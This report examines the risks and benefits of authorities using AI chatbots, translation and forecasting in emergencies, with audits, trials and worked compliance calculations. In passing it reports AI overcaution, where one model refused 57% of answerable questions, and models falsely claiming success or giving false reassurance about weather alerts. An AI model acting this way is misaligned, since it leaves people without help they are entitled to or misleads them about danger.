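Google can give two inconsistent answers on the same results page. It often shows its AI Overview together with a featured snippet, a passage taken from one website. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined the results for 1,508 real questions about pregnancy and baby care. When both features appeared, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. The figure does not show which one was wrong, and some of the differences may have been harmless. Still, a parent who sees two different answers about a baby's fever has to choose between them without help, and a resident could face the same choice about a boil-water notice.

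### How often chatbots are wrong

Researchers estimate how common such errors are by putting the same questions to several chatbots and checking the answers, since individual cases cannot show this. The results depend heavily on which questions they ask and what they count as an error.

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a test of AI answers about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information.

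Chatbots did much better in a newer test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 2,100 questions about the news in six regions to six chatbots over 14 days. All six received each day's questions at the same time, so none had longer for the relevant pages to appear online. With web search on, the chatbots answered 89 to 97% of questions correctly, compared with 51 to 61% without it.

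The models have improved, but the two tests also measured different things. The broadcasters marked an answer down for a missing source or misleading context, whereas the 2026 test counted correct answers. If 10,000 residents each asked a chatbot one question about a fire, an accuracy of 89 to 97% would still leave between 300 and 1,100 of them with a wrong answer.

Questions about a local emergency may be harder for chatbots than questions about the news. The test without web search gives some idea of how a chatbot answers when it has no recent information. It could lack information about a county's evacuation order for the first half hour, before search engines have found the order. The chatbot will probably answer correctly by the next day, when dozens of news sites have reported the order, but most people will have needed the answer the night before.

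Tests on health questions have produced more alarming figures. For an audit in the journal BMJ Open, researchers asked five popular chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025, on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* gives the main result in its title. However, Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* explains that the researchers deliberately chose subjects that attract misinformation and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Because of this, and because the tests are almost two years old, the result does not mean that half of all health answers are bad.

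People can easily drop that condition when they repeat the figure. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice*, a notice for journalists, mentions a study in which chatbots answered "just over 50%" of health questions correctly, but omits how researchers chose the questions. If this is the same audit, as seems likely from the figures, the notice would give readers too low an opinion of chatbots.

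Chatbots can also accept false medical claims, which matters more in an outbreak, when rumours spread quickly. A study published in the Lancet in January 2026 tested whether chatbots would accept fabricated medical claims. The most reliable one accepted more than 10% of them, and the worst accepted more than half, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Companies have since updated many of the models. But someone who asks a chatbot about a false cure has often just heard of it from a friend, and may describe it as an established treatment.

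Chatbots can also underestimate how urgent a situation is. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to sort descriptions of psychiatric patients into four levels of urgency, in about 112 trials per chatbot. Some chatbots placed emergencies one level too low. A person who gets such an answer may wait when they should call for help, and nobody else will know that the chatbot gave it.

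### Errors that leave no record

The known cases are a small and unrepresentative sample because incident registers depend largely on the press. For the Idaho map, the AI Incident Database (2026) lists articles from the Washington Post, Futurism and Vice. Futurism's headline described one of the invented names as a dirty joke, which probably helps explain why a mild wind forecast for rural Idaho attracted national attention. A map that put a real town ten miles from its true position would have been more misleading, but would probably have received less coverage.

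Errors are more likely to become known when they are funny, appear in public, or come from a body that reporters already watch. Most known cases are American and in English. An official chatbot could give bad advice in Burmese for months before anyone who speaks the language and knows the correct advice happened to test it.

A chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen, and the operator may hold the only other copy. Suppose a health department's chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day during an outbreak and gets 3% of them, or 60, wrong. If one wrong answer in 500 reaches a reporter, the department will see a critical story about every eight days. If the error rate doubled, the stories would come about every four days, and officials could easily mistake the increase for bad luck. They would need to check the chatbot's records to learn what had happened.

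The number of reported incidents therefore cannot be turned into an error rate, because it leaves out the wrong answers that nobody noticed and all the correct ones. Five wrong answers out of 50 would be an error rate of 10%, but five out of 50,000 would be 0.01%.

It can also be unclear whether AI caused an error. If an emergency manager drafts an alert with a language model on a personal account and the alert names the wrong road, residents and perhaps even the supervisor will assume that a person made the mistake. People may also blame AI for human errors, now that they have learned to suspect it when they see an odd name on a map.

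### Did any of these errors reduce compliance?

No evidence shows that these errors damaged public trust or compliance, and most of the cases could not have provided any. The mild wind forecast didn't require anyone to act, and New York's chatbot was advising shopkeepers, not warning people of danger. The hurricane graphic, the Waco alert and the tsunami answers did concern danger, but there is no count of how many people saw them and no record of how those people responded the next time an authority asked them to do something.

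A researcher could still test whether such errors affect compliance. When the next hurricane threatens Alabama, they could compare evacuation in the county that published the wind graphic with evacuation in neighbouring counties. They would probably find no difference, since few residents will have heard that the graphic was wrong. New York's chatbot error was far more public, but it would be odd to measure its effect by whether shopkeepers who had read about it were slower to leave a flooded basement.

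The lack of evidence is therefore weak support for the view that AI errors don't harm trust. It counts slightly more against the idea that a single error destroys trust, because people would probably have noticed a collapse even without a survey. None of these cases led to anything like the Valencia marches or the fall in Philippine vaccine confidence. But large numbers of deaths or frightened parents drove those reactions, and none of these AI errors is known to have killed anyone.

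George Washington University's notice cites a West Health-Gallup Center survey in which one in four Americans used AI for health information. About 14 million had skipped seeing a doctor or other provider because of a chatbot's advice. This suggests that many people act on chatbots' advice despite years of news stories about their mistakes. Some of that advice was surely right, since many minor illnesses need no doctor.

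An AI error can also reduce compliance without reducing trust in the authority. Someone in Hawaii who read that the tsunami warning was over and walked back to the beach was disobeying an official warning, but may have trusted the warning centre completely and believed it had given the all-clear.

BBC audience research, published alongside the broadcasters' test, found that people who see errors in AI news summaries blame the news organisation as well as the AI company, even when the AI caused the error. If people treat emergency agencies the same way, a county could lose trust when an AI wrongly summarises an order that the county wrote correctly.

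## When is it worth letting AI speak for an authority in a crisis?

An emergency office considering a chatbot or an AI translator has to decide without knowing how much an error would reduce public trust, because nobody has measured it. It also has to consider what people would get instead, which may be a clear message from an experienced official but may also be a late alert, an unanswered phone or a warning in a language they don't know.

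### The argument for caution

The case against letting AI speak for an authority rests on four claims:

1. An AI system that answers enough questions will get some of them wrong.
2. Copies of one model repeat the same error.
3. Screenshots make errors public.
4. A public error reduces compliance with later messages, including those written without AI.

If all four are true and an authority offers a chatbot to a whole state, the chatbot will eventually give a bad answer that makes people who never used it stop cooperating with the authority.

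A chatbot that answers enough questions will almost certainly get some wrong. Even if it made only one error in 100,000 answers, it would have an 86% chance of making at least one in 200,000. But people who answer phones make mistakes too, so an authority that could accept no errors could not open a phone line either. The useful comparison is between the chatbot's error rate and that of whatever people would otherwise rely on. The number of answers is also a weak objection to AI that drafts only a few alerts a year, each of which an official reads before it goes out.

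A more distinctive problem with AI is that it can repeat the same error to many people. If one of the fifty people answering a health department's phones misremembers the isolation period, about one in fifty callers who ask about it will get the wrong answer. If a chatbot has the wrong period, everyone who asks may get it, including people in other counties that bought the same product.

Buying from different companies may not solve this, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when two models both get a test question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, so the problem may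 not disappear as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in newer models. When several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. These were multiple-choice tests, in which every model can pick the same plausible wrong option, so models that write their own answers may agree less often.

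People can spread an error to everyone too. The broadcasts that called Ebola incurable reached whole countries, and a wrong address on a county's website misleads every visitor. Copies of a model don't always agree, either. New York's business chatbot and the WHO's SARAH each gave different answers when reporters repeated a question. Engineers can also correct a shared error for everyone at once, whereas a supervisor has to find and retrain the one employee who has the rule wrong.

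A chatbot's errors are easier to publicise than a phone line's because users can take screenshots, while callers seldom have a recording. But most wrong answers still go unnoticed, and the ones that spread tend to be funny or politically embarrassing. The ease of publicising errors is also no reason to prefer a human author for a phone alert, since thousands of people can photograph the alert whoever wrote it.

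The claim that one error reduces compliance with later messages has the least direct evidence. Vaccine scares in Pakistan and the Philippines spread to other vaccines, but the tornado surveys conflict on whether false alarms have any effect. Poor messages written by humans can also reduce later compliance. *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (Sutton, 2025), written testimony to the US Congress, notes that someone who turns off phone alerts after a badly written one will also miss warnings when travelling in another state. Texas, which issues the most alerts about abducted children and routinely sends them statewide, had the highest opt-out rate in a national RAND survey. That is only a correlation, but if bad messages do put people off, an authority could lose future compliance by keeping its human writers as well as by replacing them with AI.

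### How good are the human messages?

Jeannette Sutton, a sociologist at the University at Albany, studies what makes people act on a warning. She argues that every alert should state who sent it, what the danger is, where it is, when it will arrive and what to do. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) examined 6,080 American phone alerts from 2012 to 2022 and found that only 8.5% included all five details. Officials left out the source and the time most often.

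Some of these gaps were due to lack of space. According to Olson's slides, also titled *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, 69% of the alerts were of the older, 90-character kind. But according to Sutton, many officials still send 90-character messages although the limit is now 360. The sample left out the National Weather Service's alerts, so it mostly reflects the work of local and state officials.

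Even a complete alert can be hard to follow. Neighbouring counties may use "level 3", "Go Status" and "evacuation order" for the same instruction. When Sutton and her colleagues asked people about the terms "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order", a significant share could not tell which one meant they should leave now. Officials get little training in this. An office can join the national alerting system once one person has taken a two-hour online course and one person has shown they can send a message. The monthly test checks the software, and a message that reads "Test, Test, Test" is enough to pass.

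Better wording makes a difference, at least in experiments. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) tested alerts about five hazards, including a chemical release and an infectious disease. People who read a complete message in a standard format understood it better, believed it more and felt more able to act on it than people who read a typical alert. All 973 participants came from New York City, according to Sutton's slides for the European Emergency Number Association (EENA, 2025), and none faced a real danger.

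An AI tool could help officials write such messages, since it can flag a missing time or replace an acronym in seconds. Texas Connect reports that people often found AI-generated messages more credible than human-written ones. However, the format in Sutton's experiment required only a fixed list of contents and a set procedure, not a language model. Her team had already built a similar tool for FEMA, the American federal emergency agency. *Local officials have a powerful tool to warn residents of emergencies* (2025) reports that it takes the writer through a series of prompts. An office that adopts a good template may get most of the benefit without the risk of an invented road name. AI probably has the greatest advantage over a template when an unusual danger arises that no template covers, but that is also when an official will find it hardest to check the draft.

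### The cost of silence and delay

People can die if a warning never arrives. Officials have to count that harm when they decide against using AI, even if the decision prevents an error.

False information also spreads while the authority is silent. Bittle (2026) reports in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* that rumours now move too fast for emergency managers to keep up. According to Beaty, the fake tsunami videos of July 2025 began to appear within minutes of the alerts. If an office spends an hour perfecting its message, residents may act on someone else's before it is sent.

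AI can shorten only some delays. It can save the ten minutes that a tired official spends writing an alert, which could matter a great deal in a fast fire. But in Valencia, the regional government sent its alert more than twelve hours after forecasters issued their highest warning, far longer than it takes to write one. A drafting tool will not help when the delay comes from officials who have not decided to warn people, or from phones with no signal.

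People most often go without a warning because none is issued in their language. In the United States, almost 69 million people use a language other than English at home, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*, yet forecasters long issued weather warnings almost exclusively in English. Many of them also read English well, so the number who cannot follow an English warning is much smaller. GAO (2026), the American government's audit office, reports that the National Weather Service's phone alerts come in English and Spanish but television and radio alerts are usually only in English.

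Local alerts have similar problems. After the 2026 Hawk Fire in Reno, Nevada, some residents said language barriers had made the evacuation alerts harder to understand (Palma, 2026, *Some residents say language and technology barriers complicated Hawk Fire evacuations*). Translation doesn't help people whom a warning misses for other reasons. *How disaster response fails to reach the Deaf community* (Myers, 2026) describes how Deaf people can be cut off when a warning depends on hearing.

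The National Weather Service has used AI to translate forecasts and warnings since late 2023. The agency says its forecasters write in English and the software publishes the other versions in near real time. It had called its earlier manual translations labour-intensive and unsustainable, according to NewsNation's *National Weather Service to resume translating its products for non-English speakers*. In 2025 the contract with the AI company Lilt expired and the AI translations stopped, which often left no translation at all. Silver warned in *Language Access Is A Matter of Life and Death* that the gap put millions of people at risk. The agency then reinstated the contract. GAO found that the AI translations now cover five languages but not the whole country, and that the agency has no plan setting out the programme's goals and needs.

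### Better forecasts

The clearest gains from AI have come in forecasting, before anyone writes a warning. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's model predicts cyclones three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. The extra day could let officials evacuate a hospital in daylight, or wait longer before ordering an evacuation that may prove unnecessary.

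The model has also done well outside the company's own tests. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through early September 2026, its five-day storm track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than those of the US National Hurricane Center. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially predicted Louisiana.

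These gains do not show that AI should announce the forecast. The centre's blended forecast predicted Isaias's strength better than DeepMind's did. Lowry called another AI model, from the European weather centre, "absolutely atrocious" at predicting storm strength in 2025. Models' predictions can also change sharply every few hours. Human forecasters prefer to adjust gradually, and the hurricane centre accepts some loss of accuracy to do so, because a county cannot keep ordering and cancelling an evacuation. If residents saw every run of the most accurate model, they might trust it less than a steadier but slightly less accurate forecast.

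### Do chatbots change what people do?

Trials of vaccine chatbots give the best evidence that AI can raise compliance, and two large ones from 2025 came to different results.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,671 parents of girls at ten Chinese schools. Parents in a randomly chosen half of the 180 classes could use a chatbot for two weeks. It ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from official texts that public health experts had checked. By the end, 7.1% of the parents with access to the chatbot had booked or obtained an HPV vaccination for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of the other parents. Nearly half of those with access had consulted a health professional about it, compared with 17.6% of the others.

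Most of the gain was in booked appointments, partly because the preferred vaccine was scarce. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received a dose. The researchers sent parents a link to the chatbot every four days, and these reminders alone may have prompted some bookings.

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to one of two chatbots, their own government's leaflet or nothing. Parents used the chatbot or read the leaflet for at least three minutes. The leaflet raised stated intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, and the better chatbot raised it by 0.48. After 45 days, only the leaflet still had a small effect (0.17 standard deviations). Neither the leaflet nor the chatbots increased the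 number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

The chatbot in China changed whether parents acted, but not their stated willingness to vaccinate. The one in the Western trial had a brief effect on stated willingness and none on behavior. One likely reason for the difference is that parents in China had two weeks of access, so they could come back with new worries. Another is that Hou and colleagues compared their chatbot with ordinary local promotion, so they could not tell whether a good leaflet with the same reminders would have worked as well.

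There is much less evidence on sudden emergencies, and it is less encouraging. *How Does Chatbot Use Affect Perceptions of Crisis Situations?* (Bruns, 2025) describes an experiment in which 433 people used versions of an official page about floods. Those whose page had a chatbot were less willing to evacuate. A second experiment, with 190 people and a different chatbot, found no significant effects. *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 441 Florida residents talked to chatbots about hurricanes. The chatbots' tone and cultural tailoring affected how people saw them, and those perceptions were linked to how prepared people said they were. But everyone in that study used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether a chatbot is better than a web page.

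### A worked calculation

An authority can compare these benefits with the harm from a public error by counting compliers, the people who do what it asks. The numbers below are invented.

In a hypothetical outbreak, a health department that serves 2 million people runs a chatbot that gives 200,000 answers. One in 20 correct answers persuades someone to comply who otherwise wouldn't have, and one in 10 wrong answers stops someone from complying who otherwise would have. One in 1,000 wrong answers becomes public. The first public error lowers compliance across the population by 1 percentage point, or 20,000 people, and later ones don't lower it further.

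Suppose 0.5% of the chatbot's 200,000 answers are wrong, which makes 1,000 wrong answers and 199,000 correct ones. One more person complies for every 20 correct answers, a gain of 199,000 ÷ 20 = 9,950, and one fewer complies for every 10 wrong answers, a loss of 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100. Each error has a 0.999 chance of staying private, so the chance that at least one becomes public is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63.23%. If that happens, 20,000 people stop complying, so the expected loss is 0.6323 × 20,000 = 12,646. The net effect is 9,950 − 100 − 12,646 = −2,796, so on average the chatbot reduces the number of people who comply by about 2,800.

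The table repeats the steps for a chatbot with half the error rate and for a phone line. The phone line takes 20,000 calls and gets 1% of them wrong, but only one in 10,000 of its errors becomes public.

| | Chatbot, 0.5% wrong | Chatbot, 0.25% wrong | Phone line, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Compliers won by correct answers | 9,950 | 9,975 | 990 |
| Compliers lost by wrong answers | 100 | 50 | 20 |
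| Chance of a public error | 63.2% | 39.4% | 2.0% |
| Expected loss from a public error | 12,646 | 7,872 | 396 |
| Net result | −2,796 | +2,053 | +574 |

The chatbot's benefits and harms balance when about 0.34% of its answers are wrong, or one in 290. The phone line has a higher error rate than either chatbot but still does more good than harm, because it makes few errors in total and they rarely become public. But it also helps far fewer people, so the more accurate chatbot has a much larger net benefit.

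Nearly all of the lost compliance comes from the public error. The people the chatbot misleads directly hardly affect the total, although they may be the ones badly hurt. When we count compliers, a missed vaccination counts the same as a drive into floodwater, so a department that weighted the worst outcomes more heavily would need a lower error rate.

### How much depends on the 1-point loss?

No study has measured how much compliance an authority loses after a public AI error. The 1-point figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

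| Loss from the first public error | Chatbot, 0.5% wrong | Chatbot, 0.25% wrong | Phone line, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | +8,585 | +9,138 | +930 |
| 0.5 points | +3,527 | +5,989 | +772 |
| 1 point | −2,796 | +2,053 | +574 |
| 2 points | −15,442 | −5,820 | +178 |

The less accurate chatbot is worth using if a public error lowers compliance by less than about 0.78 points, and the more accurate one if the drop is less than about 1.26. Existing research is too imprecise to distinguish these values. Even the study of the AstraZeneca pauses had a margin of error of about six points either way. If the loss lasted through three emergencies, a 1-point drop in each would add up to 3 points, and none of the three options in the table would be worth using.

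The assumed benefit of one complier for every 20 answers may be too high. It is close to the 5.3-point gain in the Chinese trial, but that gain was per parent, and the parents asked a median of 12 questions each. The chatbot answered 16,950 questions and produced about 68 more bookings and vaccinations than expected, or about one for every 250 questions. At that rate, 200,000 answers would produce only about 800 compliers. With 0.5% of answers wrong, the chatbot would then be worth using only if a public error lowered compliance by less than about 0.06 points. If people would otherwise have read a leaflet that works just as well, the chatbot would add risk without any benefit.

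The assumed error rates may also be too low. General chatbots with web search got 3 to 11% of questions about the news wrong in the 2026 test, and even 3% is almost nine times the break-even rate. A chatbot that answers only from a department's approved pages should do better on a narrow subject, but the department would have to test it on thousands of questions to tell whether its error rate was 0.25% or 0.5%.

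The average result can be better when errors are concentrated in one outbreak than when they are scattered evenly, as the calculation assumes. Suppose the chatbot makes no errors in nine outbreaks out of ten, and in the tenth gets one important rule wrong and repeats the error in 10,000 answers. The average error rate is still 0.5%. In each of the nine error-free outbreaks, the chatbot gains 10,000 compliers. In the tenth, a public error is almost certain, and the net result is 9,500 − 1,000 − 20,000 = −11,500. The average over all ten is a gain of 7,850, compared with a loss of 2,796 when the errors are scattered.

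Concentrated errors therefore make a chatbot look better on average, because most outbreaks pass without a public error. They also make it more likely that one outbreak goes very badly. News that a chatbot misled 10,000 people would probably cause a loss of more than 1 point. An authority may reasonably reject a chatbot with good average results if it could not recover from the worst one.

### Which tasks are worth giving to AI?

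Forecasting is the easiest use of AI to justify. The gain is large and has been measured, a human forecaster decides what to tell the public, and people have reason to forgive a missed forecast when the best human forecasters miss too.

Using AI to draft alerts is worthwhile where the usual alert is incomplete or full of jargon and an official has time to check the facts in the new one. An office that already uses good templates has less to gain. Alerts are few enough that they may contain no errors, whereas a chatbot is certain to make some. But a single wrong road in an evacuation order could do more harm than hundreds of wrong answers about isolation periods.

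When the alternative is silence, an AI translation can be worth sending despite a substantial risk of error. Suppose an evacuation order would persuade 3,000 more people to leave if it reached them in Vietnamese, but a bad translation would send 4,000 people the wrong way. The county counts each misdirected person as five who failed to leave, for a loss of 20,000. If p is the chance of a bad translation, the expected benefit and harm are equal when 3,000 × (1 − p) = 20,000 × p, which gives p = 3,000 ÷ 23,000, or 13%. The county should therefore send the translation if it is likely to be right nine times in ten. A later loss of trust would lower the 13% limit. So would having a bilingual official who could translate the order in five minutes, because the alternative would no longer be silence.

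A chatbot is easier to justify in a long epidemic than in the first hour of a fire. During an epidemic, people ask the same questions for months, staff can correct the answers, and callers may wait a long time to reach a person. In the first hour of a fire, the facts change faster than the chatbot's source pages, and a wrong answer about a road can kill. A link to the current evacuation order is enough for a resident at that moment.

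AI-generated maps and danger graphics are mostly not worth the risk. The graphic of Isaias's winds got people's attention, but the county could have used an accurate map from the forecasters. When a reliable alternative exists, even a small risk of a public error outweighs the benefit of using AI.

### Who pays for a wrong choice?

An official chatbot gives quick answers to the people who use it, but most of those who lose confidence after a public error may never have used it. In the calculation, the service answered at most 200,000 of the 2 million people who share the loss it caused. The harm may also reach neighbouring counties, since people who turn off phone alerts because of one office stop receiving them from every office. A county that considers only its own residents will therefore take more risk than is good for the region.

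Officials' incentives can also push them to use AI too little. People can see who issued a mistranslated alert, and the mistake can end that official's career. If an office sends no Vietnamese alert, families who did not leave in time may never connect their delay to the missing alert, and nobody will call it an error. Valencia's regional president did eventually lose his office over a late flood warning, but that flood was too deadly to overlook.

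People who read little English have the most at stake in this decision. If the county refuses to use AI, they may get no warning they can read, but they are also the least able to catch a mistranslation by checking the English version. The officials who approve the system often cannot read the translation, so an error may go unnoticed until someone follows it and drives the wrong way.

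## Which safeguards prevent AI errors or limit their damage?

Some safeguards keep an authority from sending out an AI error, such as a mistranslated order. Others limit how long a wrong message circulates or warn readers that it may be wrong. Researchers have tested several of these safeguards in clinics, simulations and online surveys, but hardly any in a real emergency.

### Messages approved in advance

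An office can write its alerts months ahead and have specialists and translators check them, so that in an emergency staff only fill in details such as the place and time. The experiments by Sutton and colleagues suggest that a complete message in a standard format works better than a typical alert. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a text-to-911 service that advertised translation in 55 languages. They argue that people most often overlook the "easy" problems, which seldom need the latest technology. Writing a clear evacuation order in advance is arguably one of these problems.

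A template can fail because someone types the wrong road into a blank, or because its fixed text contains a flaw that is repeated every time the office uses it. The Australian state of Victoria has long told people to "drop, cover and hold on" in an earthquake. Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, had ChatGPT translate the advice and asked native speakers what it told them to do. In nearly half of their answers, Chinese speakers took "drop" to include lying face down, which would be dangerous. The researchers suggest that the English should tell people to sit or crawl, even if that spoils the slogan. An office that tests its templates with readers of each language before a disaster has time to make such changes.

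### Answers tied to an official text

A chatbot is safer if it has to look up the current official order and answer only from that text, giving its date and a link. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured how much access to official alerts helps by replaying American weather alerts from October 2026 through an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude. An alert was active in 69 cases and not in another 32.

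| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Some alarm when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Live alerts and the assistant's full instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Live alerts and neutral instructions | 0% | 87.5% |
| No alerts and neutral instructions | 37.7% | 96.9% |
| No alerts, and an instruction to admit this | 44.9% | 100% |

Without the alerts, the model often described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat while a warning was in force. Telling it to admit that it could not see alerts did not help. Only 12 of its 69 answers admitted this, and 31 still gave false reassurance. Fadurudeen cites another study in which telling a model to be open about failures cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. That model could see that a tool had failed, but the model in Fadurudeen's study had no sign that anything was missing.

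With access to the alerts, the assistant stopped giving false reassurance, but it was still not safe. With neutral instructions, it raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 quiet places. These false alarms disappeared under the full instructions, which told it to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency.

The official feed can also cause errors. In an early version of the data, all ten "tsunami" warnings were test messages. The assistant had no filter to stop it from presenting them as real, much like the drills in Hawaii and Waco.

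The zeros in the table come from a small pilot. Fadurudeen built the assistant, labelled all the answers alone, and revised the categories after a first count put the full system's rate of false reassurance at 9.1%. Most of the alerts were long-lasting and none had the highest severity rating, so the test was easier than one using fifteen-minute tornado warnings would be.

### Human sign-off

In medicine, human review of AI drafts catches many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. If 1 in 20 draft alerts contained a serious error and reviewers caught the same share, about 1 in 160 released alerts would still contain one. Omissions, such as a closed road left out of an alert, are particularly hard to spot because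 the draft contains no incorrect text for a reviewer to notice.

Reviewers also make worse decisions when the AI is wrong but plausible. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this tendency automation bias and says its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

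These physicians were not dealing with an emergency like an approaching fire. Kellij and Kerstholt argue in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* that people with less attention to spare are more prone to automation bias. If so, the 88% is probably optimistic for an alert that has to go out within three minutes.

Careful review can use up the time that AI saves. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians edited nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them, and that measured time savings were inconsistent. Translation looks more promising. Ayvazyan and colleagues quote the US National Weather Service as saying that AI cut the time its Spanish forecasters needed for hurricane products from an hour to less than ten minutes. They infer that staff were checking at least some of the output.

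An office can make sign-off stricter by having the reviewer write down the zone, route and shelter from the map before reading the draft. A reviewer who reads the draft first is more likely to overlook a mismatch between it and the map. Planting a wrong road in some drafts during drills would show how many of these errors reviewers miss.

### Checks by native speakers

People fluent in both languages can still miss bad translations. The participants in the earthquake study were 62 Chinese-speaking and 55 Spanish-speaking students at universities in Australia and Spain, many of them training as translators. ChatGPT had translated "do not use a doorway" into Spanish with a word that usually means "door". Only 44% of the Spanish speakers understood that they should not shelter under the frame. The Spanish speakers then received the English original and revised the translation, but only 13% changed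 that phrase.

Ayvazyan and colleagues deliberately filled the text with problem passages. The translations date from October 2024, and six months later ChatGPT translated the doorway passage correctly but still mistranslated "drop". Asking what readers would do had exposed an error that most of the revisers missed. An office can do the same by showing the translation to a native speaker who has not seen the English and asking, "What would you do now?"

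Few offices could find speakers of 55 languages at night, but an office with limited help can assign the speakers it has to the messages where a translation mistake would do the most harm. For *CrisiLangs* (2026), a multilingual collection of crisis warnings, researchers used machine translation for the background material but had a native speaker translate and adapt each warning.

### Refusal and transfer to a person

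A chatbot can decline a question that its sources do not answer and pass the person to a staff member. Declining the hardest questions may be the easiest way to bring its error rate below the break-even level worked out earlier, but people dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of 18 AI responses. They were most satisfied with correct answers. They rated false answers as less accurate, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals.

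In one experiment, explaining why a system refused to answer raised users' satisfaction only when refusals were rare. Users also rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. The experiment used general questions and did not test refusals that offered other help, such as a transfer to a person. An authority may reasonably accept some dissatisfaction to avoid giving a dangerous answer, but someone who gets no answer may ask a worse chatbot.

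Models can also refuse to answer far too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one model seldom invented answers but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. If a health department's chatbot receives 2,000 questions a day and transfers 5% of them to staff, they have 100 extra calls to take. At 57%, they would have 1,140, and most callers would probably wait too long for the transfer to help.

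### Expiry times, error logs and withdrawal

An expiry time guards against outdated advice by stopping a system from repeating a message after a set hour unless an official renews it. Météo, which began translating Canadian weather reports in 1977, handled texts that were useful for only about six hours. An evacuation order may need review every hour, and a page on handwashing once a year. Letting an order expire too early is dangerous because residents may take its disappearance as permission to go home. The system should prompt staff to renew or cancel an order before it expires, and tell residents which they have done.

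An office can use a log to find everyone who received a wrong answer, but only if the log records which version of the official text each answer used. Suppose the isolation period changes from five days to ten at noon, and the chatbot keeps using the old page until four o'clock. Staff can then search for every answer from those four hours that used the old page. Without the version number, they would have to read all the answers or wait for complaints.

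Reaching those people is harder. A chatbot inside an app can post a correction in the same conversation and send a notification, but a web page has no way to contact anonymous visitors. Collecting phone numbers would solve that problem but might discourage people from asking about an infection. A withdrawal also has to include a new message, since Hawaii's cancellation left the false warning on people's phones. Forwarded screenshots cannot be recalled, and none of the studies described here measured how many recipients a withdrawal reaches.

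### Do disclaimers make people more careful?

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" relies on readers to check the answer, which people in an emergency may be unable to do. In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) had 25 people without first-aid training treat a bleeding mannequin while an early version of ChatGPT acted as the 911 operator. It told about half of them to move the victim's body and a fifth to use a tourniquet, which can do harm in the wrong situation. Only five participants controlled the bleeding properly. The other twenty trusted the AI as much as those five did, and hardly anyone questioned it. The study was small and the model is now obsolete, but people may defer to newer models in the same way.

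*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports the clearest test of a standard warning, a randomised trial with 186 medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses, then read a message attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other one. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. They were already sceptical of ChatGPT, so a warning could add little, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

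In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review such studies and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. Links to sources worked better, probably because they make an answer easier to check. Explanations could do harm by leading people to rely more on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked promising, though the evidence is limited. A notice of this kind on a county chatbot might read, "This service may not know about roads closed in the last hour."

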